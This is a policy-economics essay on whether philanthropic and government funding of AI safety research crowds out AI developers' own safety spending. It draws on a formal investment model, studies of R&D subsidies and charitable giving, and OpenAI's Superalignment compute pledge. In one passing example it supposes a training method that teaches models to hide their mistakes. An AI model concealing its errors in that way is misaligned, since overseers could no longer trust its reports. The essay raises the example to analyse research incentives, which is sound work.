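A developer can cut its own research only to the extent that outside research can replace it. Outsiders often work on older or smaller models and seldom have access to unreleased ones, so a developer may have to repeat much of the work on its own systems. In the example with 100 units, suppose the outsiders' 5 units are worth only 2.5 to the developer. It then wants 10.25 units of safety research and pays for 7.75 itself, which is 2.25 fewer than the 10 it paid for before. The crowding-out rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

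Developers also leave much research undone because they would pay for it while others got most of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar case about exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and produces knowledge that competitors can use. It concludes that companies probably do too little of this research and that public grants remain essential.

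However, a developer that spends too little on safety can still cut what it does spend. If it spends 10 on a problem when society would want it to spend 50, it could withdraw that 10 in response to a subsidy. Market failure is a good reason to want more safety research, but it doesn't guarantee that a subsidy will produce it. The safest research to subsidize is work on which developers would otherwise spend almost nothing. People who make the commercial-incentive argument reach much the same conclusion, since they consider it much less useful to fund work that a developer might well publish itself within a few months.

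Outside safety research can also make a developer's own safety work more worthwhile. If a nonprofit discovers that a widely used training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the developers that use it have a new problem that only they can fix in their own models. Redwood Research regards such evidence as a core way to increase a developer's willingness to pay for safety, at least where the developer shares the researchers' values but has underestimated the risk. If developers spent more on safety as a result, the crowding-out rate would be negative.

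### Safety spending that is not commercial

Some developers say they pursue more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has promised to give at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. But experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

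In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also expects the founders to keep control indefinitely through a special share. If both judgments are right, Anthropic may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify, and new shareholders could not easily stop it. Neither Ortutay's reporting nor Mowshowitz's reading shows how much of Anthropic's safety budget goes beyond what profit would justify.

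Even a developer with no interest in profit might cut its safety spending. If it wants AI to be safe and doesn't mind who does the research, a good result from a university reduces the need for its own work, just as it would for a commercial developer. But it may spend the savings on another safety problem. The commercial-incentive argument allows for this, since saving a company money is a benefit if the company really does pursue the good of humanity and does so sensibly.

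A developer will cut its safety spending least if it values having its own safety team regardless of what outside researchers achieve. It might want the team to attract recruits, or because it trusts only its own staff to work on unreleased models.

### Tsoy's model of safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how complete crowding out can follow from ordinary profit-seeking. In the paper's model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation.

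The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each of them. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

and the symbols have these meanings:

- k is the firm's own safety investment, measured in data points for safety training.
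- n is the upstream investment that all the firms share, also in data points. Tsoy counts it from 1, so n = 1 means no upstream investment.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is how well the upstream data carry over to the firm's own tasks. The upstream investment is worth n^ρ of the firm's own data points.
- a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the size of the extra cost from accidents, which safety training reduces.
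- β, a positive number, is how quickly this extra cost falls as the data increase.

The firm's choice also depends on two other quantities, A and λ. A is the profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. A depends on the size of the market, the number of competitors and how similar their products are. λ is the price the firm pays for each data point of its own.

The firm loses Ab / (k + n^ρ)^β in profit because of accidents and pays λk for safety training, and it chooses k to make the sum as small as possible. One more data point saves it βbA / (k + n^ρ)^(β+1) and costs λ. It therefore keeps buying until the two are equal, which happens when k + n^ρ reaches

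k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So k_m is the total amount of safety investment the firm wants, from any source. It buys whatever the upstream investor has not supplied:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The maximum is there because the firm can't buy less than nothing.

The table shows the results for the invented values β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and bA/λ = 10,000, which give k_m = 100. In the last column, λ starts at 1, so the firm's spending initially equals the number of data points it buys.

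| Case | Upstream contribution, n^ρ | Firm's own investment, k* | Total | Firm's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upstream investment (n = 1) | 1 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| n = 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| n = 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| n = 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| n = 1, firm's price λ halved | 1 | 140.4 | 141.4 | 70.2 |
| n = 1, accident cost b doubled | 1 | 140.4 | 141.4 | 140.4 |

Raising n from 1 to 2,500 gives every firm the equivalent of 49 more data points, and every firm buys 49 fewer. The total stays at 100 until n reaches 10,000, when the upstream investor supplies all of it. Upstream investment improves safety only beyond that point, and the total doubles to 200 at n = 40,000.

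Crowding out is complete here, rather than 90% as in the first example, because the price of a data point does not depend on how many the firm buys. The firm saves λ on each data point it does not buy, and these savings do not become less valuable as they accumulate, so w is zero in the earlier formula.

A legal minimum raises the threshold. If a regulator required a total of 150, a firm with no upstream help would buy 149. With n = 2,500 it would buy 100, and the total would still be 150. A funder that pays for safety work the law already requires is therefore giving money to the companies, unless it supplies more than the legal minimum.

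In Tsoy's paper, the upstream investor is the company that provides the model, and the firms that cut back are its customers. Tsoy does not discuss philanthropy, so treating an outside funder as the upstream investor and AI developers as the travel agencies extends the paper's analysis. This extension is reasonable only if developers pay for accidents themselves and can use outside research much as an agency uses a safer model. A funder can also choose research that no firm wants, whereas Tsoy's provider invests in what firms will pay for through higher fees.

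The paper also excludes catastrophic risks and covers lower-impact errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. This matters a great deal for the extension because a catastrophe could harm the public far more than it could ever harm the company responsible, so developers probably want only a small part of the research worth doing to prevent one. If k_m were 10 instead of 100, raising n to 2,500 would increase the total from 10 to 50, and hardly any of the gift would be lost.

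Results like these depend on how the model is set up. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a provider and a specialist firm under minimum safety standards, and find that a weak standard can reduce safety investment. In Tsoy's model, neither a minimum standard nor upstream investment reduces total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to using a simpler cost function and not directly modeling competition or bargaining over fees.

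### Lump-sum gifts, discounts and matching grants

A lump-sum gift gives the developer a fixed amount of research, or the money for it, and leaves the price of the next unit unchanged. In the extended model, developers offset the entire gift unless it exceeds the research they would have done themselves. A price subsidy lowers λ, so even a small one affects how much research the developer chooses to do. Halving λ raises total research from 100 to about 141.

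The discount still crowds out some of the developer's own spending. With λ at 1, the funder pays half the price of 140.4 data points, or 70.2, but the total rises by only 41.4. The developer's spending falls from 99 to 70.2, because it would have bought most of those data points at full price. The crowding-out rate is therefore 0.41. It would be lower with a smaller β, because the benefits of more data would fade more slowly and the developer would respond more to a discount.

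A grant that matches a developer's spending dollar for dollar also halves the price, but a cap on the match can remove the incentive to buy more. If the funder matches only the first 50 data points, the developer saves the price of 25 but still pays full price for the hundredth, so it buys 99 as before. The match then works like a lump sum, as does any discount with a cap that the recipient would have exceeded anyway.

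Matching only the increase works much better. If the funder pays half the price of every data point beyond the first 99, the developer still buys 140.4, because its next data point costs the same as under the full match. The funder pays 20.7 instead of 70.2, and the developer's own spending rises to 119.7. But it is hard for the funder to know that the developer would have bought 99 without a match. The developer has an incentive to claim a lower figure, or to cut back this year to qualify for more next year. Any discount also gives developers a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

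Discounts don't always work. If upstream investment has reached 40,000, developers buy nothing, and halving λ to 0.5 leaves the total at 200. A discount also has no effect on research that a developer values too little to do even at half price, so that research needs a grant to somebody else. Discounts suit research that developers already do in some quantity.

In Tsoy's full model, a discount for one company can also crowd out investment by another. The provider earns higher fees partly by saving its customers the cost of safety training. If a subsidy makes that training cheaper, the provider saves them less, so it has less reason to invest. With ρ = 0.5, halving the firms' price cuts the provider's investment to a quarter, as long as the firms still buy some safety training themselves. A provider that had chosen n = 2,500 would choose 625, and its contribution would fall from 50 to 25.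 The firms would more than make up for this by buying 116.4 data points, bringing the total to 141.4. But a funder that looked only at the firms it subsidized would overestimate the subsidy's effect.

A subsidy for the provider avoids this problem. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little even from the industry's point of view, because it must share the gains with its customers when they bargain over fees. A regulator could subsidize the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. But if the firms are investing too, a modest subsidy for the provider only replaces some of their investment. The subsidy raises total investment only once the provider supplies everything the firms want.

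Research results can also act like a discount. If a nonprofit publishes software that halves the cost of safety testing, it effectively halves λ for every developer that uses the software. Total safety rises by 41%, while each developer's spending falls by 29%. A fall in developers' safety budgets therefore doesn't show that the project failed.

Tsoy notes that a regulator can raise b, the cost of accidents, by increasing fines. A credible demonstration that a model is unsafe might also raise b by making customers and courts less forgiving. Doubling b raises the total to 141.4, as halving λ does, but the developer pays for the whole increase, and its own spending rises from 99 to 140.4.

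So the kind of research a funder supports matters. Developers can most easily cut their own safety spending in response to finished work they can adopt directly, even though that work may look the most practical to fund.

### Researchers who accept less pay

Researchers can also subsidize a developer by accepting lower pay. A researcher who could earn $600,000 a year on a developer's capability team but accepts $450,000 to work on safety there is giving the developer $150,000 a year. Some people in the field think such researchers should regard the difference as comparable to a donation. Others reply that many safety jobs at large developers are about safety in name only, and that no philanthropist would pay for the work.

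The commercial-incentive argument makes the gift look even less useful. If the company would have filled the post anyway at $600,000, her sacrifice saves it $150,000 and adds no research, apart from any difference between how well she does the job and how well the alternative hire would have done it. The company probably spends most of the savings on capabilities.

But if many researchers accept lower pay, safety research becomes cheaper and the developer has a reason to do more of it. In Tsoy's model with the same numbers as before, a 25% fall in the cost of safety research raises the total amount of safety research by 15% and reduces the developer's spending on it by 13%. The real effect would be smaller, because a safety team also needs computing, which would not become cheaper.

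A satirical post, *it will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, presents an extreme version of the idea. A company wants to hire a certain number of safety-minded researchers because they give it credibility with governments and the public. Together, the researchers could demand substantial safety measures in return. The company instead offers each of them a tiny improvement in safety. Each accepts because it is better than no improvement at all, so the company gains credibility while conceding almost nothing. The author calls it a joke article that nonetheless "captures a true dynamic".

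One commenter objected that the joke assumes a single AI company, when several developers would have to bid against each other for safety researchers, as they do for other staff. If two of them each value the researcher in the example at $600,000, neither can keep her for $450,000 for long, because the other would gain by offering $500,000. Her willingness to work for less then doesn't lower her pay, so there is no subsidy.

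Competition between developers protects safety researchers' pay less when many new applicants prefer safety work, because pay can then fall at every developer at once. It also doesn't help a researcher who considers only one developer responsible enough to work for. Comparing the pay of equally skilled people on safety and capability teams would help settle the matter, since equal pay would suggest that competition has removed the discount on safety work.

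Keeping people out of these jobs would raise pay, but it would also leave developers with fewer safety researchers, and that loss outweighs the higher pay if the research is what matters. A simpler way for a researcher to avoid subsidizing her employer is to insist on the full $600,000 and donate what she doesn't need to safety work elsewhere. Redwood Research points out that valuable employees who might quit can also bargain for changes in safety policy, and that they are well placed to choose the changes and check that the company makes them.

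## What studies of research subsidies and donations found

Tsoy's model gives a crowding-out rate of one, but modest changes in its assumptions bring the rate below a half, so the usual rate can only be learned from data. Most of the data concern government support for research and development (R&D) in private firms, which economists have studied since the 1950s, and government grants to charities.

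### Thirty-three results and no verdict

In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler compared 1,564 American firms and found that those with government contracts had a smaller share of their staff doing research for the firm itself. When they left out firms that did no research, the difference almost disappeared. Among firms with more than 5,000 employees, the difference reversed.

Later work was equally inconclusive. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results and counted how many showed net substitution, meaning that private research spending fell when public spending rose.

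| What the study compared | Found net substitution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, business lines or firms | 9 | 19 |
| Industries or countries | 2 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 33 |

The other 22 found that public and private spending rose together, or found no clear relationship. David and colleagues thought the more careful studies tended to find that the two rose together, but they declined to average the results. The studies covered different countries, industries, decades and kinds of public money. Many of the American studies looked at defense contracts. A firm that wins a research contract may spend more of its own money because it hopes to sell the finished product to the government, an incentive that a grant doesn't provide. When the economist Frank Lichtenberg counted the government's purchases from each firm separately, the apparent effect of research contracts on private spending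 disappeared.

A correlation between public and private research spending is weak evidence that one affects the other, because both can respond to the same event. After biologists learned to splice genes, governments and drug companies both had good reason to spend more on biotechnology, regardless of what the other spent. In AI safety, an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could easily lead both philanthropists and developers to spend more on monitoring. Their budgets would then rise together even if each philanthropic dollar displaced 50 cents of developers' spending.

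Officials also prefer to fund firms that are good at research, and those firms spend more on it anyway, which can make subsidies appear to increase private spending more than they do. Lichtenberg found that firms with more federal money mostly spent more of their own. But when he followed the same firms over time, an increase in federal money went with a decrease in private spending, though errors in the federal figures could have exaggerated this reversal. Before-and-after comparisons can have the opposite bias, because firms often do preparatory research to win an award, and the comparison misses this increase in spending before the money arrives.

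Two of the smaller studies in the review are relevant to safety grants. Tor Jakob Klette and Jarle Møen examined Norwegian grants that required high-technology firms to pay half the cost of a project. The firms took their half from their normal research budgets, so total research spending rose only by the government's half. The crowding-out rate was zero, but the matching requirement drew no extra private money. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy research. The executives estimated that their firms would add 6 cents of their own over two years for each extra federal dollar, but would cut 25 cents over two years and another 19 in the third for each federal dollar lost. If safety funding works the same way, ending a subsidy could reduce research by more than starting it had increased it.

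### Why access to money matters

David and colleagues set out a simple model that explains some of the disagreement. A firm ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next one would earn less than it costs to finance. Once the firm has spent its own profits, it must borrow or sell shares, which costs more.

Suppose that returns fall and the cost of money rises at steady rates, and that a grant pays for research the firm could have chosen anyway. The model then implies a crowding-out rate of

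c = v / (v + u)

where v is how much the return on the next project falls with each unit of research, and u is how much the cost of money rises with each unit the firm raises. The formula has the same form as the one for a developer that divides its budget between safety and capabilities. The rising cost of money has taken the place of the rising value of the capability work the developer gives up.

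A start-up that has spent its savings and can't borrow has a very large u, so c is close to zero and nearly the whole grant becomes new research. If u equals v, the firm cuts its own research spending by 50 cents for every dollar of the grant. A large company that can raise any sum at the same interest rate has a u of zero. It was already doing every project worth its cost, so it replaces its own money with the grant and c is one. c can be negative if investors take a grant as a sign of quality and offer the firm cheaper funding.

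### Small-business grants in the United States

Studies of the US Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) support both ends of this range. Since 1983, federal agencies with large research budgets have had to set aside part of that money for grants to small firms. An early grant pays a firm to test an idea, and the firm can then apply for a larger Phase 2 grant to develop it.

The best-known finding of complete crowding out comes from Wallsten (2000), *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*. *The R&D Boondoggle*, also by Wallsten, explains the method for a general audience. The data covered 513 firms involved in the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program from 1990 to 1992, some with Phase 2 awards and some without. To separate the effect of the awards from the quality of the firms, Wallsten used the total SBIR budget of the agencies from which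 each firm could have won money. Agencies have to spend these budgets, so a firm that could win money from agencies with larger budgets tends to win more awards, whatever its quality.

Each award was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending, and a typical award was worth about $500,000. This estimate rests on only 81 publicly traded firms, because other firms don't have to disclose their research spending. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 per award, or about $0.20 to $2 of the firm's own spending crowded out per dollar awarded. The method also fails if firms that could apply to the agencies with the largest budgets were cutting research for other reasons. The Defense Department had the largest SBIR budget, and defense spending was falling at the time.

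Wallsten blames the selection rules, which required officials to choose proposals for their technical merit and commercial potential. Private investors look for the same qualities. Supporters then cited the commercial success of funded projects as proof that the program worked, although the firms might well have paid for those successful projects themselves. Some firms had also made a business of winning awards, with 61 of the 513 winning more than ten each in three years.

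Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about the Energy Department's part of the same program. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition, and the budget determines how far down the list the awards go. The last winner and the first loser are probably very similar firms, so a sudden difference in their later outcomes is likely due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Howell (2019), a report for the department, describes rankings from 1995 to 2013 in its renewable and fossil energy programs.

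An early-stage grant, typically about $150,000, nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014). Patents and revenue also rose, and the effects were stronger for firms short of money, as the formula would predict. The grant more likely helped by paying for a prototype, which let investors see whether the technology worked, than by certifying the firm's quality to them, an explanation Howell doubts.

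Wallsten and Howell disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Wallsten studied Phase 2 awards, and Howell also found little benefit from those. According to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the larger Phase 2 grant had no measurable effect except for a small increase in patents, weighted by how often they were cited. Almost 40% of the early-stage winners never applied for it. Both results are consistent with a program in which the small first grant reaches firms that can't get money elsewhere, while the larger second grant often goes to firms that can or to projects that investors have passed over. Howell did not measure firms' own research spending, though, so the study provides no crowding-out rate to compare with Wallsten's.

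### Newer and larger studies

Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, applied a cutoff design to a large Czech program and measured research spending. Their data cover 1,183 firm-project pairs, from more than four years before each project began to more than eight years after. The conference poster of the same name reports that in small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.5 units of additional research spending. If that total includes the subsidy itself, the firms and their other funders added 1.5 units, and the crowding-out rate was –1.5.

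The Prague think tank IDEA (2023) found that at large firms in the same program, public funding rose at the expense of private funding for as long as the project lasted. So the same program rules apparently produced crowding out in one group of firms and the opposite in another.

Governments set defense research budgets largely for military reasons, not because an industry has promising ideas, so changes in those budgets help show how public funding affects private spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used predicted changes in defense research to estimate this effect, with data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. It found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry raised privately funded research there by roughly 5%. These percentages alone don't give a crowding-out rate, which also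 depends on how large public funding was to begin with.

The defense result is consistent with Wallsten's, because a company can spend less of its own money on the exact project the government funds while it and its competitors spend more on related work. Wallsten looked at recipients' spending one or two years later and would have missed any increases at other firms. Moretti and colleagues looked at whole industries, which would include those increases. A safety funder needs both kinds of measurement, because one developer may cut its own team and use published results while the same results lead another developer to expand.

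Reviews mostly find that the average effect of subsidies on private research is near zero or positive. Becker, in *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, reports that earlier studies found crowding out, while more recent ones find that subsidies usually stimulate private research. Another review, *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D*, reports that most studies find stimulation, a minority find partial crowding out, and complete crowding out appears only in small parts of the samples.

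Dimos and Pugh's *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, a statistical analysis of 52 studies published since 2000, is probably the most careful summary. After correcting for the tendency of journals to publish striking results, it rejects crowding out but finds no substantial "additionality", a term economists in this field often use for extra private spending on top of the subsidy. In other words, it finds that nearly all of a subsidy becomes new research, but that firms add little extra spending of their own.

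Individual estimates vary around this average. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40 to 45% of the estimates in earlier reviews show either no additional private spending or crowding out. Becker reports evidence from some countries that the stimulating effect grows with the size of the subsidy up to a point, then shrinks and eventually turns negative. Some of the apparent stimulation may also come from firms relabelling other spending as research.

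### When new money raises wages

All these studies measure spending, which can rise without any more research being done. Most of a research budget goes to salaries, so if a government suddenly spends more and the number of trained researchers stays the same, employers compete for them and wages go up.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that government research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the study covered 1968 to 1994, and the main winners were the aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers needed for defense projects. Mining, civil and chemical engineers did not benefit. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a program that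 seems to have added 100 units of research would really have added between 67 and 77.

Higher wages also affect employers that received no subsidy. A computer manufacturer without federal money still had to pay its engineers more, and could afford less research. David and colleagues point out that the effect of higher wages can look like stimulation in the statistics. In Tsoy's model, with the same numbers as before, a 10% rise in the price of safety research lowers the amount a developer buys by about 5% but raises its spending by about 5%. An economist who saw only the developer's accounts would conclude that the subsidy had encouraged safety research.

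How much of a subsidy goes into wages depends on how many people higher pay attracts. If a 1% rise in pay brings in e% more researchers, then the share of a small funding increase that buys additional research time is e / (1 + e). If e is 0.5, a third of the new money buys research time and the rest raises pay. If e is 2, two-thirds buys research time. In an earlier working-paper version of their study, Moretti and colleagues also examined wages and employment and concluded that most of the increase they had found in private research spending reflected more research rather than higher pay.

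For AI safety researchers, e is uncertain and probably varies a lot by type of researcher. Many machine-learning engineers could move into safety work within months if the pay were right. People who can lead a new research program are much scarcer, and a funder can't train them in a year. Coefficient Giving's spending is growing so fast that some of it probably goes into higher pay. Its grant to Resolution depends partly on how well Resolution hires, which suggests that the funder sees people as a bottleneck.

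Unlike with Goolsbee's engineers, the effect of higher pay here depends on which teams researchers leave. If they leave capability teams, the subsidy slows capability research while adding to safety research, and both effects help a funder who cares about the balance. If they leave developers' own safety teams, safety research merely moves from one employer to another. Fellowships that bring in newcomers initially add researchers rather than raising the pay of existing ones or moving them between employers, although a fellow can later take a capability job.

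AI agents that do research make the supply much more flexible. A funder can rent twice as many agents within a month, but it can't double the number of experienced alignment researchers that quickly. Unless the funder is a very large customer, its order will hardly affect the price of agents. If agents like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers can do most of the work, e is large and very little of a grant goes into higher prices.

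But the agents need chips, whose supply is also limited in the short run. If everyone tried to expand research through agents at once, the price of computing would rise much as engineers' wages did, though chipmakers can build factories faster than universities can train a generation of scientists. People also still have to choose the problems and check the results. Where agents produce more than people can check, extra money for agents adds little and raises the pay of good supervisors. Cheap agents therefore weaken the wage effect without removing it, and may concentrate it on a small group of senior people.

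### When funders crowd out one another

Other donors, like developers, can cut back when a new funder arrives. The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that, under certain conditions, moving money from one donor to another does not change the total they give. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended the result and showed when it no longer holds.

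Suppose two donors, Ada and Ben, have 60 units each and support the same safety nonprofit. Each cares equally about the nonprofit's total budget and the money he or she keeps for other purposes, and neither minds who pays. Each gives until the nonprofit's budget equals what he or she has left. (Formally, each maximizes the product of the two amounts, taking the other's gift as given.) They give 20 each, so the nonprofit has 40 and each donor keeps 40.

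| Case | Ada has | Ben has | Outside grant | Ada gives | Ben gives | Nonprofit's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 moves from Ada to Ben | 50 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Government taxes each 5 and grants 10 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| An outsider grants 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| 30 moves from Ada to Ben | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

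Moving 10 from Ada to Ben changes only who pays. A government grant financed by taxing the two of them also leaves the budget unchanged, because each treats the tax as part of the gift and cuts the rest by the same amount. Money from an outsider does raise the budget, since it makes the group richer as a whole, but only by a third of the amount given. With 20 donors like these, the budget would rise by less than 5% of that amount.

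The last case is an exception. With only 30, Ada would rather take money out of the nonprofit than give to it, but she can't, so she gives nothing. Ben gives more, and the total rises. As Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found, redistribution is neutral only if nobody loses more than they were giving.

The other conditions fail more often. Many people give partly for the satisfaction of having given, which James Andreoni called "warm glow", and somebody else's gift is a poor substitute for that. Donors often don't know how much the government or other donors have given. A charity can also respond by changing how much effort it puts into fundraising, which the model leaves out.

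Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied that last possibility with records from more than 8,000 American charities. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) they estimated that a dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the drop came from charities doing less fundraising, and very little from donors deciding the charity no longer needed their money.

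A safety nonprofit that wins a large grant might stop writing other applications and send its director back to research. Some of that is welcome, since fundraising takes time and money. But a funder that wants the nonprofit to have a larger budget can try to limit crowding out by requiring continued fundraising or paying for a fundraiser. Neither would help if donors had lost interest. Money the nonprofit does not raise stays with its donors, who may give it to another safety group.

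A later study of British charities found no crowding out on average. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith compared charities that won grants from the national lottery's fund with charities that applied but were turned down. The winners' other income did not fall, and small charities gained the most, much as small firms did in the Czech program.

Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of earlier studies in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017). In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 64 cents on average, while in studies of real donations it raised giving by 6 cents. Part of the gap is probably because subjects in an experiment learn exactly how much the government has given and often have little else to think about, whereas ordinary donors rarely read a charity's accounts.

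The main funders of AI safety are more like the experimental subjects than like the public. They are few, they talk to one another, and they ask what would happen to a project without their money. A small donor who expects Coefficient Giving to cover any good proposal has little reason to contribute, and Coefficient Giving may hold back if it expects others to pay. So crowding out on a single grant could be close to complete. The field would lose much less if the displaced funder had another safety project to support, which is more likely for these funders than for a donor who gives to one hospital. The loss would be large if the displaced money went to a different cause or sat unspent for lack of good proposals.

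### Which results apply to AI developers

The encouraging studies mostly cover recipients that struggle to raise money, such as young energy companies or small Czech manufacturers. New safety nonprofits and university groups without sponsors are in a similar position, so a crowding-out rate near zero is a reasonable guess for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble the large Czech firms and Wallsten's publicly traded companies, for which the results were worse.

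Developers are short of computing, if not of cash, so outside support might well add to their total research, as it does for a start-up. But nearly all of these studies measure a firm's total research spending, and a safety funder needs to know the effect on its safety spending. If a developer with too few chips used all of a gift of computing and kept its own total spending the same, such a study would find no crowding out, even if the developer had moved its own chips from safety to capabilities.

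The little evidence on the make-up of research budgets is discouraging. Albert Link's 1982 study of 275 American firms, which David and colleagues include in their review, found that federal funding was associated with higher private spending on research overall and on development, but lower private spending on basic research. This is a concern for safety funders because much safety research, like basic research, has benefits that are slow to arrive and hard for one company to keep. Link compared different firms in a single year, so unmeasured differences between industries may explain some of the pattern.

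Profitability probably matters more than size. Wallsten attributed complete crowding out to officials picking projects that firms already wanted to do, and David and colleagues describe the same pressure on any agency that needs to show successes. A safety funder faces this pressure too. If it judges grants by how quickly developers adopt the results, it will favor work that makes products more reliable, which developers have the best reasons to pay for themselves. Research on problems that no customer has noticed will look worse by that measure but will displace much less of developers' own spending.

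Frontier AI is also a concentrated industry, and the nearest precedent is Sematech, a research consortium of American semiconductor companies that the government helped to fund. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members reduced their own research spending, and suggested that the consortium had made some duplicate research unnecessary. A few AI developers that all read the same published safety work could likewise cut their own safety research. Such cuts need not reduce progress in either industry if they eliminate only true duplicates. But repeating tests of a safety method on different companies' models is useful, because a method that works on one may fail on another.

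For research done outside companies, the most relevant study in the review is Andrew Toole's work on American medicine. Toole compared public spending on basic research at universities and other nonprofits with drug companies' research spending in seven areas of medicine. A 1% increase in the stock of public research led to about 0.5% more private research, but only after six to eight years. Drug companies responded because the discoveries pointed to medicines they could sell. An AI safety discovery may not point to anything a developer can sell, and if it does, the extra spending could go to capabilities. Even a favorable response would be of limited use to a funder worried about the next few years if it took as long as in medicine.

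## What AI developers have done with their safety budgets

AI developers have published only a few figures about safety, and these measure different things. Economists who study drug companies, by contrast, have decades of data on research spending.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

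OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team had to compete for computing power in OpenAI's ordinary quarterly allocation, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. It did publish experiments on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI then gave the remaining team members, about 25 people, other jobs in the company.

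According to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later investigation by *The New Yorker* found that the team received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on the schedule and scope of the commitment. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the last was the plan, the team was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it. OpenAI has since said that it still upholds the commitment, which it describes as covering safety work across the company. This description is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence.

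The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing capacity OpenAI had already secured. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at that rate from 1 unit in the first year, it would total 40 units over four years. A fifth of the first year's unit, provided each year for four years, is 0.8 units, or 2% of that total.

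Kahn's sources gave several explanations for the shortage, none involving outside funding. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win it more chips. One source thought the problem had existed from the start. Leike blamed the shortage on the company putting products ahead of safety. The flypaper effect depends on someone inside an organization defending a budget, and the team no longer had such a person.

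Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. According to the commercial-incentive argument, a developer will pay for that kind of safety work with or without a subsidy, since it helps with the next product.

### Newer figures on computing, money and staff

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate is one of a set of measurements that Anthropic proposes for the whole industry in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others cover how much research AI does by itself and how well people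 oversee AI agents.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research takes 55% of Anthropic's computing, as in Gan's model, safety research takes 3.3% of the total, somewhat less than Gan assumes. The figure also covers only one week, so a single large experiment could have raised or lowered it.

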